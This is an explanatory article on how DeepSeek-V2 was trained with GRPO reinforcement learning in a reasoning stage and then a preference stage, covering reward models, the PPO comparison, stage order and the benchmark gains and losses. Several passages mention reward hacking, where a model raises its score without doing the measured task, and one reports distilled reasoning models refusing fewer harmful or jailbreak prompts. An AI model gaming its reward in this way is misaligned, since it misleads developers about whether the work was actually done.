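# Two-stage reinforcement learning in DeepSeek-V2: reasoning first, then human preferences

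## How does reinforcement learning with GRPO train a language model?

DeepSeek-V2 is a large language model released in May 2024 by the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to its model card, it has 236 billion parameters, of which 21 billion are active for each token (a word or piece of a word). According to second-hand accounts of the company's technical report, reinforcement learning began with a reasoning stage that rewarded code and mathematics, followed by a preference stage that rewarded helpfulness, safety and compliance with rules. *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (2024), the company's own report on a programming model built from an intermediate version of DeepSeek-V2, states that DeepSeek-V2 used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that scores each answer relative to other answers to the same prompt.

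### Pre-training, imitation and reward

A chat model usually goes through three kinds of training. Pre-training adjusts the network's parameters to predict the next token in trillions of tokens of text. The resulting model can continue almost any document, but it hasn't been trained specifically to answer questions. For supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect prompts paired with good answers and train the model to reproduce the answers token by token. SFT uses much less data than pre-training. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 was pre-trained on 10.2 trillion tokens and fine-tuned on an instruction dataset of 300 million tokens.

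Imitation depends heavily on the quality of the examples, which someone has to produce. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model instead writes its own answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. According to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, a later DeepSeek paper in *Nature*, this reduces annotation work because a smaller set of human judgements, or even a fixed rule, can replace a written answer to every prompt.

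One source of scores is a reward model, a neural network trained to rate answers. Wolfe's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* explains that it is usually a copy of the language model with an extra output that produces a single number. Reward models are most commonly trained on pairwise comparisons, in which a person or another model picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. This is easier than grading each answer on an absolute scale. Training then pushes the preferred answer's score above the rejected one's. The standard loss function comes from the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that one answer beats another depends only on the gap between their scores. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, while an answer with a two-point lead has about an 88% chance. Once trained, the reward model can score a single answer without comparing it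 to another.

A reward model can learn from single labelled answers as well as from pairs. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on the company's later reasoning model, describes one reward model of each kind. For helpfulness, DeepSeek assembled 66,000 pairs of answers. It used an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, to judge each pair four times with the answers in random order, and kept only pairs with a clear margin. It also matched the lengths of preferred and rejected answers across the dataset so that the reward model would not simply learn to favour long ones. For safety, it used 106,000 prompts with answers labelled "safe" or "unsafe" and trained the reward model to classify each answer separately.

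For some tasks, a rule-based reward can replace the reward model. The rule might compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run a program against a set of tests. A rule is harder to game than a neural network, but it only works where correctness can be checked, and even there it can be crude. *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* notes that some programming prompts come with too few tests to catch every faulty program. DeepSeek therefore trained a reward model on the compiler's pass-or-fail verdicts. On two in-house sets of LeetCode programming problems, using this model's scores as the reward gave better results than using the raw verdicts. By contrast, *DeepSeek-R1* used no neural reward models for its reasoning tasks, citing reward hacking (raising the score without doing what the score was meant to measure) in large-scale training.

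### One round of GRPO

GRPO needs only a numerical score for each answer, and the score can come from any source. The same algorithm can therefore train a model on both verified mathematics and human preferences.

A round starts with a batch of prompts. For each prompt the current model writes a group of answers, which differ because the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the February 2024 paper in which DeepSeek introduced GRPO, used 64 answers per question, and *DeepSeek-R1* used 16. The reward model or rule scores every answer in the group. The algorithm then subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. For a group of *G* answers with rewards *r*₁ to *r*_G, the result for answer *i* is its advantage:

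$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

A positive advantage means the answer scored above the model's average for that prompt. In the basic version, every token in an answer receives the same advantage, so training reinforces a pointless detour in a correct solution along with the rest. *DeepSeekMath* also tests a finer method, which scores each reasoning step and gives each token the sum of the normalised rewards for the steps from that point on. This worked better than scoring only the outcome in tests on a model with 1.3 billion parameters.

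To update the model, GRPO divides the probability the model now assigns to each token by the probability it assigned when it wrote the answer. This ratio starts at 1. The objective multiplies the ratio by the advantage and averages over the tokens of each answer and over the group. Maximising the objective makes the tokens of above-average answers more likely and those of below-average answers less likely.

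A few samples could otherwise move the model a long way, so GRPO clips the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one. With a limit of 0.2, for instance, making a token in a good answer more likely stops increasing the objective once the token is 20% more likely than before. Making a token in a bad answer less likely stops increasing the objective once the token is 20% less likely. The objective uses the smaller of the clipped and unclipped values, so, as Wolfe explains, the limit applies only when a token's probability has moved in the right direction. If an update has moved it the wrong way, clipping doesn't limit the correction.

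Clipping matters more when the model updates more often between rounds of sampling. In *DeepSeekMath* it updated once per round, when the ratio was still 1, so there was nothing to clip. *DeepSeek-R1* split each round's 8,192 answers into 16 batches and updated on them in turn, so the later batches came from a slightly outdated version of the model. It used a very loose clipping limit of 10 in the first RL stage. DeepSeek found that a lower limit could remove the learning signal for many tokens and a higher one could make training unstable.

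The last term in the objective penalises the model for drifting from a reference model, usually the model as it stood after SFT. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures this drift. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities differ more. The penalty helps prevent over-optimisation of the reward model, whose scores become less reliable as answers move away from the kind it was trained on. *DeepSeekMath* gave the penalty a weight of 0.04. *DeepSeek-R1* used 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps, which lets the model change much more. Some later work on mathematics drops the penalty. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), which rewards only correct answers, omits it to encourage exploration. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) also omits it but keeps the advantage formula above and a rule-based check.

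### A worked example

Suppose the model writes four answers to a mathematics question and only the first is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25. The squared distances from the mean are 0.5625 for the right answer and 0.0625 for each wrong one. They average 0.1875, and the square root of that, the standard deviation, is 0.433. The right answer's advantage is 0.75 divided by 0.433, or about 1.73. Each wrong answer gets −0.25 divided by 0.433, or about −0.58. The same arithmetic for other results gives:

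| Right answers out of four | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | no signal |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.433 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.433 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | no signal | – |

Training strongly reinforces a rare success and strongly discourages a rare failure. When all four rewards are equal, every reward equals the mean and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. *AgentMath* (2025) adds a small constant to the standard deviation, so the division is valid and every advantage is zero. A question that the model always or never solves therefore provides no reward signal, and the computing time spent on its answers is largely wasted. *Reasoning Curriculum* keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer. The questions that produce such groups change as the model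 improves.

Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the differences between rewards. Rewards of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50 produce the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 0. This isn't a problem when a rule returns only right or wrong, but a reward model returns finely graded scores, so a small gap that is mostly noise can cause as large an update as a real difference in quality.

Answer length causes a separate distortion. The *DeepSeekMath* objective averages over the tokens in each answer, so a token in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens is discouraged only a tenth as strongly as it would be in a wrong answer of 100 tokens. *CLGRPO* (2025) describes a later variant, Dr. GRPO, that removes the division by length to correct this bias and changes the advantage estimate to balance training across easy and hard tasks.

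### How GRPO differs from PPO

GRPO takes clipping from Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a 2017 algorithm that became the usual choice for training language models on human preferences. The two methods differ mainly in how they set the expected reward for an answer. PPO trains a second network, called the value model or critic, to predict the complete answer's reward from each point in an unfinished answer. The advantage then depends on how the actual reward compares with those predictions. GRPO has no value model and uses the group's mean reward as the expected reward.

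Dropping the value model saves a lot of memory and computation, since it is typically about as big as the model being trained. A value model is also hard to train well, because the reward usually comes only at the last token and the value of every earlier token has to be learned from that one score. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* adds in its supplement that long reasoning makes this harder, because the language model may later revise or contradict what it wrote at the start.

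One drawback of GRPO is that it must generate several answers to every prompt. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes this as partly an advantage over traditional training on human feedback, which scored one response at a time and learned slowly. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) concludes that GRPO can match PPO's performance more efficiently.

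PPO and GRPO also apply the drift penalty differently. PPO, as usually applied to language models, subtracts a penalty from the reward at every token, so a longer answer can accumulate a larger total penalty. DeepSeek argues that this may discourage long answers, which matters when a model needs many tokens to reason. GRPO puts the penalty directly into the objective instead of the reward.

DeepSeek compared PPO and GRPO on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, using DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, a model with 16 billion parameters, of which 2.4 billion are active per token. PPO has a setting, λ, that sets how much the advantage depends on the value model's predictions during the answer rather than on the answer's final reward. With λ at 0.95, the default in most open-source versions, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO, but at 1.0 it came close. At 1.0 the value model serves only as a baseline,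 so the result fits the view that its predictions partway through an answer were the weak point.

The company that invented GRPO ran this single comparison, on one fairly small model and one benchmark. The result gives little reason to think that GRPO's best performance would exceed that of a well-tuned PPO. GRPO's practical advantages are better supported. It requires training one fewer large network and searching over one fewer sensitive setting, which matters more for a model of DeepSeek-V2's size.

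### What GRPO changed in DeepSeekMath

DeepSeek first tested GRPO on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model that had already gone through SFT. The training used about 144,000 questions related to MATH and to GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Accuracy rose from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH and from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K. It also rose from 84.6% to 88.8% on CMATH, a Chinese benchmark outside the RL training data, so the gain extended beyond the kinds of question used in training.

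Another experiment, on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, compared GRPO with a simpler method that reinforces every correct answer equally and ignores wrong ones. GRPO did better, which *DeepSeekMath* attributes to GRPO's graded rewards and penalties. The comparison doesn't fully isolate their effect, because GRPO's scores came from a reward model while the simpler method used a rule.

*DeepSeekMath* also examined what RL had improved by sampling many answers to each question and measuring how often the most common answer was right and how often at least one answer was right. RL raised the first figure but not the second. The paper interprets this to mean that RL made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce, without improving its fundamental capabilities. It suggests that this limitation may come from the training setup, which reused questions from SFT and sampled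 answers in a basic way.

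## How did DeepSeek-V2's two stages work, and why did reasoning come first?

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V2 with GRPO twice, using different prompts and rewards each time. This was new for the company, whose January 2024 model, DeepSeek LLM, had only a short preference step after SFT (Mohanty, *The DeepSeek Series*, 2025). That step used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a reward model.

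Second-hand accounts agree on the outline of the two stages but give few details. *Reinforcement Learning Enhanced LLMs* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) covers both stages in a single sentence. *Revisit DeepSeek Key Papers*, a blog post covering the company's work up to January 2026, lists code and mathematics reward models for the reasoning stage, and helpfulness, safety and rule-based reward models for the preference stage. Neither account gives the number of prompts, the length of each stage or the method of combining the rewards. The blog post puts the SFT dataset at 1.2 million examples, while Mohanty puts it at 1.5 million, perhaps because they count different things.

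### The reasoning stage

In the reasoning stage, DeepSeek applied GRPO to code and mathematics prompts and scored the responses with a trained reward model. *DeepSeek-Coder-V2*, the June 2024 report on a related model, describes how DeepSeek built such a reward model.

The larger version of DeepSeek-Coder-V2 has the same architecture and size as DeepSeek-V2, and started from a copy of it trained on 4.2 trillion tokens. But DeepSeek then trained the copy on another 6 trillion tokens, of which 60% were source code and 10% mathematics. The DeepSeek-Coder-V2 report describes RL only on code and mathematics, with no separate preference stage. It shows how DeepSeek handled rewards in these two areas in mid-2024, but doesn't establish what the company did with DeepSeek-V2.

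DeepSeek gathered code and mathematics prompts for the sister model and filtered them to about 40,000. Every code prompt came with test cases. DeepSeek used known solutions to label the mathematics answers, and used the compiler and tests to label programs 1 if they passed every test and 0 otherwise. It called the result "preference data", although the labels recorded correctness rather than human preferences. DeepSeek trained a reward model on these labels and used its scores during RL.

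Because some tests were incomplete, DeepSeek trained a network to predict the compiler's verdict instead of using that verdict directly. Suppose a prompt asks for a function that returns the largest number in a list, and every test list contains at least one positive number. A faulty program that starts its running maximum at zero will pass all the tests, even though it returns zero for a list of negative numbers. A correct program will also pass, so both get a reward of 1, and GRPO gives them the same advantage and reinforces the mistake along with the correct solution.

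A reward model learns from programs written for many prompts. If the tests for other prompts catch this kind of mistake, the model may learn to associate it with failure and score the faulty program lower here. That is one plausible reading of DeepSeek's claim that the reward model was more robust than the raw compiler signal and generalised better.

Graded scores can also provide a training signal when every program in a group fails. If four programs all fail, the compiler gives each a 0, and GRPO gets no signal from the group. A reward model might score them 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 (invented numbers), which would give the last program an advantage of about 1.63. This helps if that program is nearly right. If the scores are just noise, GRPO strongly reinforces a program that doesn't work.

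After the reward model clearly outperformed raw compiler verdicts on the in-house LeetCode problems, DeepSeek used it in all later experiments for the project. The result is evidence that the method worked for code, but it comes from one company's private tests of a related model.

The reward model also had weaknesses that the comparison doesn't rule out. It learned from the same incomplete tests, so if they regularly missed a mistake, it would have learned to give high scores to programs with that mistake. It could also have been vulnerable to reward hacking, because a network can give a high score to a program that only looks right. DeepSeek later avoided such models in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning tasks for this reason.

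The argument about incomplete tests doesn't extend easily to mathematics, where a program can compare the final answer with the known one. This check accepts a bad derivation that ends in the right number and may reject a correct answer written in an unexpected form. But *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* gives no separate reason for using a reward model in mathematics, and its published comparison covers only code.

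### The preference stage

The preference stage covered requests whose responses no compiler or answer key could check. Two of its rewards, helpfulness and safety, can conflict. Full instructions for making a poison help the person who asked but endanger others, while a model that refuses every request is safe but useless. Using separate rewards for the two was established practice. Meta had already used separate helpfulness and safety reward models for Llama 2 in 2023, as Lambert and Timbers note in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (2026).

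It is less clear what the rule-based reward measured. It may have been a fixed check, such as whether an answer followed a required format. The term can also refer to a model that applies written rules. Wang and colleagues describe how OpenAI used GPT-4 as a "rule-based reward model". GPT-4 classified each answer using a rubric written by people, and OpenAI used the classifications to reward refusals of harmful requests and suitable answers to harmless ones. Such a classifier can cover subtler rules than a fixed check, but it can also misclassify an answer.

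A simple way to combine several rewards is to multiply each by a weight and add the results. In the following invented scores, answer A is more helpful, answer B is safer, and both follow the rules.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Rules | Total with equal weights | Total with weights of 2, 0.5 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.65 |

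B wins with equal weights. The rules score is the same for both answers, so it makes no difference. A leads by 0.3 on helpfulness and trails by 0.7 on safety, so A wins when the weight on helpfulness is more than about 2.3 times the weight on safety.

GRPO makes this choice of weights matter more. If A and B were the only answers in the group, the winner would get an advantage of 1 and the loser −1, however narrow the gap between their totals. A small change in the weights around the tipping point would therefore switch the model from learning to write answers like B to learning to write answers like A.

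For *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek assigned each general prompt to either a helpfulness or a safety dataset and scored the answer with the corresponding reward model. The published formula then adds rewards for format and consistent use of language. Because no answer is scored for both helpfulness and safety, the balance between them depends on how many prompts of each type the training includes and how strongly the model learns from them.

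Shanghai AI Laboratory took a different approach with InternLM2. According to Wang and colleagues, the lab trained a single reward model whose focus changes in response to an added prompt, aiming to reconcile conflicting preferences such as helpfulness and harmlessness.

### Why DeepSeek separated the stages

Wang and colleagues explain the two stages only briefly, saying DeepSeek found that they had "distinct characteristics". According to second-hand notes on the company's technical report, which give a fuller explanation, the model's ability in mathematics and code kept improving over a longer period of training than was possible with general data.

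If that is right, a single run with an even mix of prompts would be a poor compromise. Suppose preference training stops helping after 500 steps and reasoning training after 5,000 (these numbers are also invented). Stopping the mixed run early would leave the model's reasoning undertrained, while continuing to the end would keep optimising the preference rewards long after they stopped helping, with a growing risk of reward hacking. Separate stages allow each kind of training to run for as long as it helps.

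However, a developer could get much the same effect in a single run by making only one in ten prompts general. So the observation about training length supports giving the two kinds of data different amounts of training, but separate stages are only one way to do that.

Separate stages also make it easy to change other settings between them. In the second RL stage of *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek lowered the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token, from 1 to 0.7 because higher temperatures at that stage produced incoherent text. The best strength for the drift penalty also varies by subject. For DeepSeek-V3.2, DeepSeek's December 2025 model, a weak penalty or none worked best for mathematics, while other areas needed a stronger one, according to *Revisit DeepSeek Key Papers*. These findings come from later models, but they make it more plausible that reasoning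 and preference training had "distinct characteristics" in DeepSeek-V2 as well.

Different rewards may also interfere with each other. Lambert and Timbers argue that mixing mathematics, code and agentic tasks (in which a model takes actions with tools) in one RL run eventually trades some abilities off against others. Some developers reduce interference by limiting which part of the output a reward covers. For *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek applied the helpfulness reward only to the final summary, to limit its effect on the reasoning. OpenAI went further with its o1 model and applied no preference training to the model's internal reasoning, according to Wang and colleagues. Unlike training in stages, both methods require a model that separates its reasoning from its final answer. In staged training, however, a later stage can still damage what the model learned earlier.

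### Why reasoning came first

The argument about training length doesn't explain why reasoning came first. In the invented example, the 5,000 steps of reasoning training could come before or after the 500 steps of preference training, and the argument would hold either way. There are several possible reasons for putting reasoning first.

One possible reason for putting reasoning first is that the last stage has the most influence on the behaviour users see. A long reasoning stage rewards correct answers, not a polite tone, a readable style or a tendency to refuse dangerous requests, so if it came last, it could undo some of the preference training. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental model that DeepSeek trained only with rule-based rewards on reasoning tasks, gives some support to this idea. It reasoned well, but its text was often hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. When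 DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language in *DeepSeek-R1*, the text became more readable and performance fell slightly.

R1-Zero is an extreme case, though, because it had no SFT before RL. A model that had already been through SFT and preference training would start with much better behavior, and the penalty for drifting from a reference model would help preserve it.

If the last stage has the most influence, a preference stage at the end could also damage the reasoning that the first stage built. *Revisit DeepSeek Key Papers* describes this kind of loss, called catastrophic forgetting, as a common problem in multi-stage training. Putting preferences last makes sense if the preference stage does less damage to reasoning than a final reasoning stage would do to learned preferences. A shorter final stage would make that more likely.

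This suggests another possible reason for the order, that preference training has to be short. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model's second RL stage lasted 1,700 steps, with general prompts and preference rewards used only in the last 400, and that more steps with these rewards could lead to reward hacking. A short stage could still come first. But if its effects would fade during thousands of later steps on mathematics and code, there is a reasonable argument for putting preference training last, as DeepSeek-V2 did.

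A third possible explanation is that a model needs solid reasoning skills before it can safely learn from less reliable rewards. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, argues this about DeepSeek-R1: rule-based rewards protected reasoning skills while they were fragile, and adding neural preference rewards became feasible only once those skills were solid. This explanation fits DeepSeek-V2 less well, because its reasoning stage already relied on trained reward models. Its code and mathematics rewards were probably still more reliable than its helpfulness rewards, because correctness is easier to verify than helpfulness.

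Other developers have used the opposite order. Lambert and Timbers show that Tülu 3 (November 2024) and Olmo 3 (December 2025), two openly documented projects from the Allen Institute for AI, were trained with SFT, then DPO on preferences, then RL with verifiable rewards. Zhipu AI's GLM-5 (February 2026) is closer to DeepSeek-V2, with RL for reasoning first, then for agentic tasks and finally for general behaviour. The Allen Institute's models show that preference training can come first in a working system. They don't refute DeepSeek's choice, because DPO learns directly from preference pairs and may suit a different place in the sequence from GRPO with a reward model. A direct test would be to train the same model in both orders with the same data and rewards.

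## What did reinforcement learning gain and cost DeepSeek-V2?

Reinforcement learning made DeepSeek-V2 better at code, mathematics and open-ended questions in Chinese, but its scores fell slightly on four tests of knowledge and general reasoning. These results come from DeepSeek's model card, which lists scores after SFT and again after both RL stages. When training a model to suit human preferences makes it worse at other tasks, researchers call the loss an alignment tax.

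### Earlier work on the alignment tax

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reported an alignment tax, a loss of ability on some tasks after training on human preferences, in InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. OpenAI trained GPT-3 with SFT and then with PPO, using a reward model based on people's rankings of its answers. People preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to the same-sized GPT-3's about 85% of the time. But InstructGPT became worse than GPT-3 at reading comprehension, choosing a plausible ending for a passage, and translating French into English.

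OpenAI greatly reduced these losses without lowering the preference ratings by mixing the PPO updates with updates that made pre-training text more likely. The reward model scored answers to users' requests, so an update could raise the reward while damaging an ability that those requests rarely called for. Continuing to train on pre-training text helped preserve such abilities.

The alignment tax can grow as preference training continues. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) tracked it in OpenLLaMA-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*. After SFT, they repeatedly sampled several answers to each prompt, kept the one with the highest reward and trained the model on it. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension kept getting worse, while scores on common-sense questions improved at first and then fell.

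The most effective remedy they found was to average the model's parameters from before and after preference training. If θ₀ stands for the parameters after SFT and θ for those after preference training, the averaged model is:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta$$

Setting α to 0 gives the SFT model, and 1 gives the fully trained one. Intermediate values recover some of the lost ability but lower the reward. Averaging gave a better trade-off than almost every alternative, including stopping early and penalising changes to the parameters. It also beat replaying pre-training text on two of three benchmarks, even when the replayed text was four times the size of the preference data. Lin and colleagues suggest that replay did poorly because even that much text was only about 0.01% of the pre-training data.

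### DeepSeek-V2's scores before and after RL

Like the OpenLLaMA experiment, DeepSeek's model card uses the model after SFT as the starting point. The scores below are percentages, except for AlignBench, which is out of 10.

| Benchmark | What it tests | After SFT | After RL | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Knowledge of many academic subjects, in English | 78.4 | 77.8 | −0.6 |
| BBH | Varied reasoning tasks chosen for their difficulty | 81.3 | 79.7 | −1.6 |
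| C-Eval | Chinese exam questions | 80.9 | 78.0 | −2.9 |
| CMMLU | Knowledge of many subjects, in Chinese | 82.4 | 81.6 | −0.8 |
| HumanEval | Writing short Python functions | 76.8 | 81.1 | +4.3 |
| MBPP | Basic Python problems | 70.4 | 72.0 | +1.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | Recent programming-contest problems | 28.7 | 32.5 | +3.8 |
| GSM8K | School-level word problems | 90.8 | 92.2 | +1.4 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 52.7 | 53.9 | +1.2 |
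| AlignBench | Open-ended questions in Chinese | 7.74 | 7.91 | +0.17 |

Every skill that the reasoning stage rewarded improved, and code improved most. Mathematics scores rose less than in DeepSeek's first test of GRPO, where it added roughly five points on both MATH and GSM8K. DeepSeek-V2 had less room to improve on GSM8K, where it already answered more than 90% of the questions correctly.

The losses were also small in percentage points, but when a score starts high, a small change in points can mean a much larger percentage change in mistakes. On C-Eval, the share of wrong answers rose from 19.1% to 22.0%, about 15% more mistakes. On GSM8K, it fell from 9.2% to 7.8%, about 15% fewer.

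The drop in the BBH score is surprising because BBH tests reasoning. Its tasks include logic puzzles and questions about language, so training on mathematics and code may not have helped with them. But on AlignBench, which isn't limited to code and mathematics, the reasoning score rose from 7.30 to 7.45 and the language score from 8.17 to 8.35.

Reinforcement learning raised DeepSeek-V2's overall AlignBench score above that of Baidu's ERNIE Bot 4.0 (7.89) but left it just below that of a version of GPT-4 (8.01). A language model grades the answers on this benchmark, so a higher score may partly reflect a style that the grader rates highly.

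A model may score lower on a knowledge test because it forgot facts, or because it knows the answer to a multiple-choice question but writes a discussion instead of clearly naming one option. We can't tell which from the published scores.

SFT had already changed most of these scores far more than RL did. Between the pre-trained model and the SFT model, HumanEval rose from 48.8 to 76.8, GSM8K from 79.2 to 90.8 and MATH from 43.6 to 52.7. SFT may also have hurt performance on CMMLU, where the score fell from 84.0 to 82.4, twice the later drop from RL. These comparisons are rougher than those between the SFT and RL models, because developers often prompt pre-trained models and chat models differently.

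### How much the model card can show

The model card has no error bars, and chance could explain some of the changes. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so a gain of 4.3 points means the model solved seven more. For a score near 80% on a test of that size, the standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) is about 3 points. On MMLU, which has about 14,000 questions, the standard error is about 0.35 points, but the score fell by only 0.6.

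All five code and mathematics scores rose, and all four scores for knowledge and general reasoning fell. This overall pattern is more convincing than most of the individual changes. If each score had been equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, the chance of exactly this result would be 1 in 512. Related benchmarks tend to move together, so the real probability is higher.

The card also has no scores from between the two stages, so readers can't tell which stage caused a particular loss. The drop on C-Eval could have come from the preference stage, as in InstructGPT, or equally from the reasoning stage, when the model trained only on code and mathematics.

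The gains are also net figures across both stages. HumanEval might have risen by 4.3 points in the reasoning stage and then stayed level, or it might have risen by 6 points and then lost 1.7 in the preference stage, a loss the table wouldn't show. The card can't show whether the reverse order would have done worse.

DeepSeek credited the preference stage with better conversation. *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* reports that DeepSeek-V2 Chat did slightly better than the company's programming model on three tests of open-ended answers, and attributes the difference to DeepSeek-V2's "general-purpose alignment stage". On one of them, MT-Bench, which tests two-turn conversations, DeepSeek-V2 Chat scored 8.97 out of 10 and the programming model scored 8.77.

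This explanation is plausible, but the programming model's extra pre-training, mostly on source code, could also have made it worse at conversation. The model card includes no safety benchmark, so it doesn't show how the preference stage affected safety, one of its main goals.

### When training for reasoning weakens other abilities

Research from 2025 and 2026 has looked at the opposite problem, in which training for reasoning makes a model less helpful or less safe. *Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhao, Sui and colleagues, 2026) compared four reasoning models with the chat models that other developers had built them from. All four were made by distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning.

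The reasoning model s1.1-32B had the largest losses compared with the original chat model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. It scored 37.34% on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, down from 77.26%, and 43.77% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, down from 67.07%. It refused 49.38% of the harmful requests in the StrongReject benchmark, down from 95%.

A larger model, R1-Distill-Llama-70B, lost much less. It scored 76.89% on IFEval, compared with 89.83% for the original model, and its refusal rate on StrongReject was 89.17%, compared with 95.63%. It scored slightly higher than the original on MMLU-Pro and refused more jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safety training.

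Zhao and colleagues found that the models often focused on the content of a request and overlooked its format. In one case, a user asked for an answer ending with an exact phrase. R1-Distill-Llama-70B planned a suitable answer but added "the" to the final sentence, so it failed the test.

They then tried changing how much reasoning the models wrote, without further training. Making R1-Distill-Llama-70B answer immediately raised its refusal rate on jailbreak prompts from 28.25% to 89.10% but lowered its MMLU-Pro score from 71.57% to 41.17%. Replacing s1.1-32B's reasoning with a short summary raised its MMLU-Pro score to 69.61%, slightly above the original chat model's, but its IFEval score recovered only to 54.16%.

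The MMLU-Pro recovery suggests that distillation hadn't erased the model's knowledge, but OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the summaries and may have corrected some of the reasoning.

These results probably overstate the danger for DeepSeek-V2's reasoning stage, because distillation is a form of SFT and tends to cause more forgetting than RL. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert describes a visual navigation experiment in which researchers trained a model on one set of directions and tested it on another. RL raised accuracy on the unfamiliar directions from 80.8% to 91.8%, while SFT cut it to 1.3%.

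The likely reason is that RL trains a model on answers it has written itself. These answers are already fairly probable under the model, so learning from them requires smaller changes than imitating someone else's text. In another study that Lambert covers, how much a model forgot correlated closely with how far it had drifted from its starting point, measured by KL divergence. A new task can be solved in many ways, and RL tended to find solutions close to the original model.

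RL can still cause forgetting. In *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that handles images and text. When they trained it only on reasoning tasks, seven of nine benchmark scores rose and two fell. The larger drop was on LISA, where the model must pick out the part of an image that a question describes.

They also tested ways to prevent the losses by mixing in general data, such as tasks that involve locating objects and reading text in images. The table shows the two benchmarks where scores fell and two that test reasoning.

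| Training | LISA (finding objects) | OCRBench v2 (reading text) | MMMU-Pro (academic questions) | MathVerse (mathematics with diagrams) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 65.13 | 39.49 | 25.55 | 26.29 |
| Reasoning data only | 57.58 | 38.55 | 33.87 | 40.74 |
| Mixed data, equal weights | 65.18 | 38.06 | 31.91 | 36.07 |
| Mixed data with a drift penalty | 65.08 | 39.56 | 29.59 | 33.98 |
| Mixed data with changing weights (RECAP) | 67.24 | 39.72 | 34.15 | 40.83 |

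Simply mixing the data restored the LISA score but lost part of the reasoning gain. Adding a KL penalty reduced that gain further. Lambert reports a similar trade-off when training a model to use a computer terminal, where a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward.

RECAP, Phan and colleagues' proposed method, avoided this trade-off on these four benchmarks. During training, it gives more weight to objectives that are still improving or fluctuating and less to those that have levelled off. For example, a model soon learns to put its answers in the required format, so RECAP reduces the weight on that objective and devotes more of the training to getting the answers right.

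The size of RECAP's advantage is a little surprising, because the weights don't vary much. RECAP scores each objective by adding a measure of its recent improvement to a measure of its instability, then weights it in proportion to *e* raised to one-fifth of that score. Late in training, the reasoning objective had an instability of about 0.3, while the format objective's was close to zero. If neither was still improving, the reasoning objective would get only about 6% more weight. The published table also has no error bars, so the benefit of mixing in general data is clearer than the benefit of adjusting the weights.

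The experiment resembles DeepSeek-V2's reasoning stage more closely than the distilled models do, because it used GRPO on a narrow set of tasks. It shows that a reasoning stage can cause losses like those on DeepSeek's model card without preference training. But it used a much smaller model, and the run on reasoning data alone had no drift penalty, so the size of its losses is a poor guide to how much DeepSeek-V2 lost in each stage.

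## How far did DeepSeek-V2 anticipate DeepSeek-R1, and did the order last?

DeepSeek-V2's model card gives no scores for the model between its two RL stages. DeepSeek did publish scores for each stage of training DeepSeek-R1, its January 2025 reasoning model, which also learned reasoning before human preferences. But R1 used different rewards for reasoning, had a second round of SFT between its two RL stages, and was trained on reasoning until the end of the process. DeepSeek later abandoned this order. By September 2025 it had merged both kinds of training into one stage, and in April 2026 it replaced that stage with a method for combining separate specialist models.

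### DeepSeek-V3 mixed the two kinds of training

R1 started from the pre-trained version of DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek released in December 2024. DeepSeek used GRPO again to train V3's own chat version. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes prompts covering coding, mathematics, writing, role-playing and question answering, but no separate stages of reinforcement learning.

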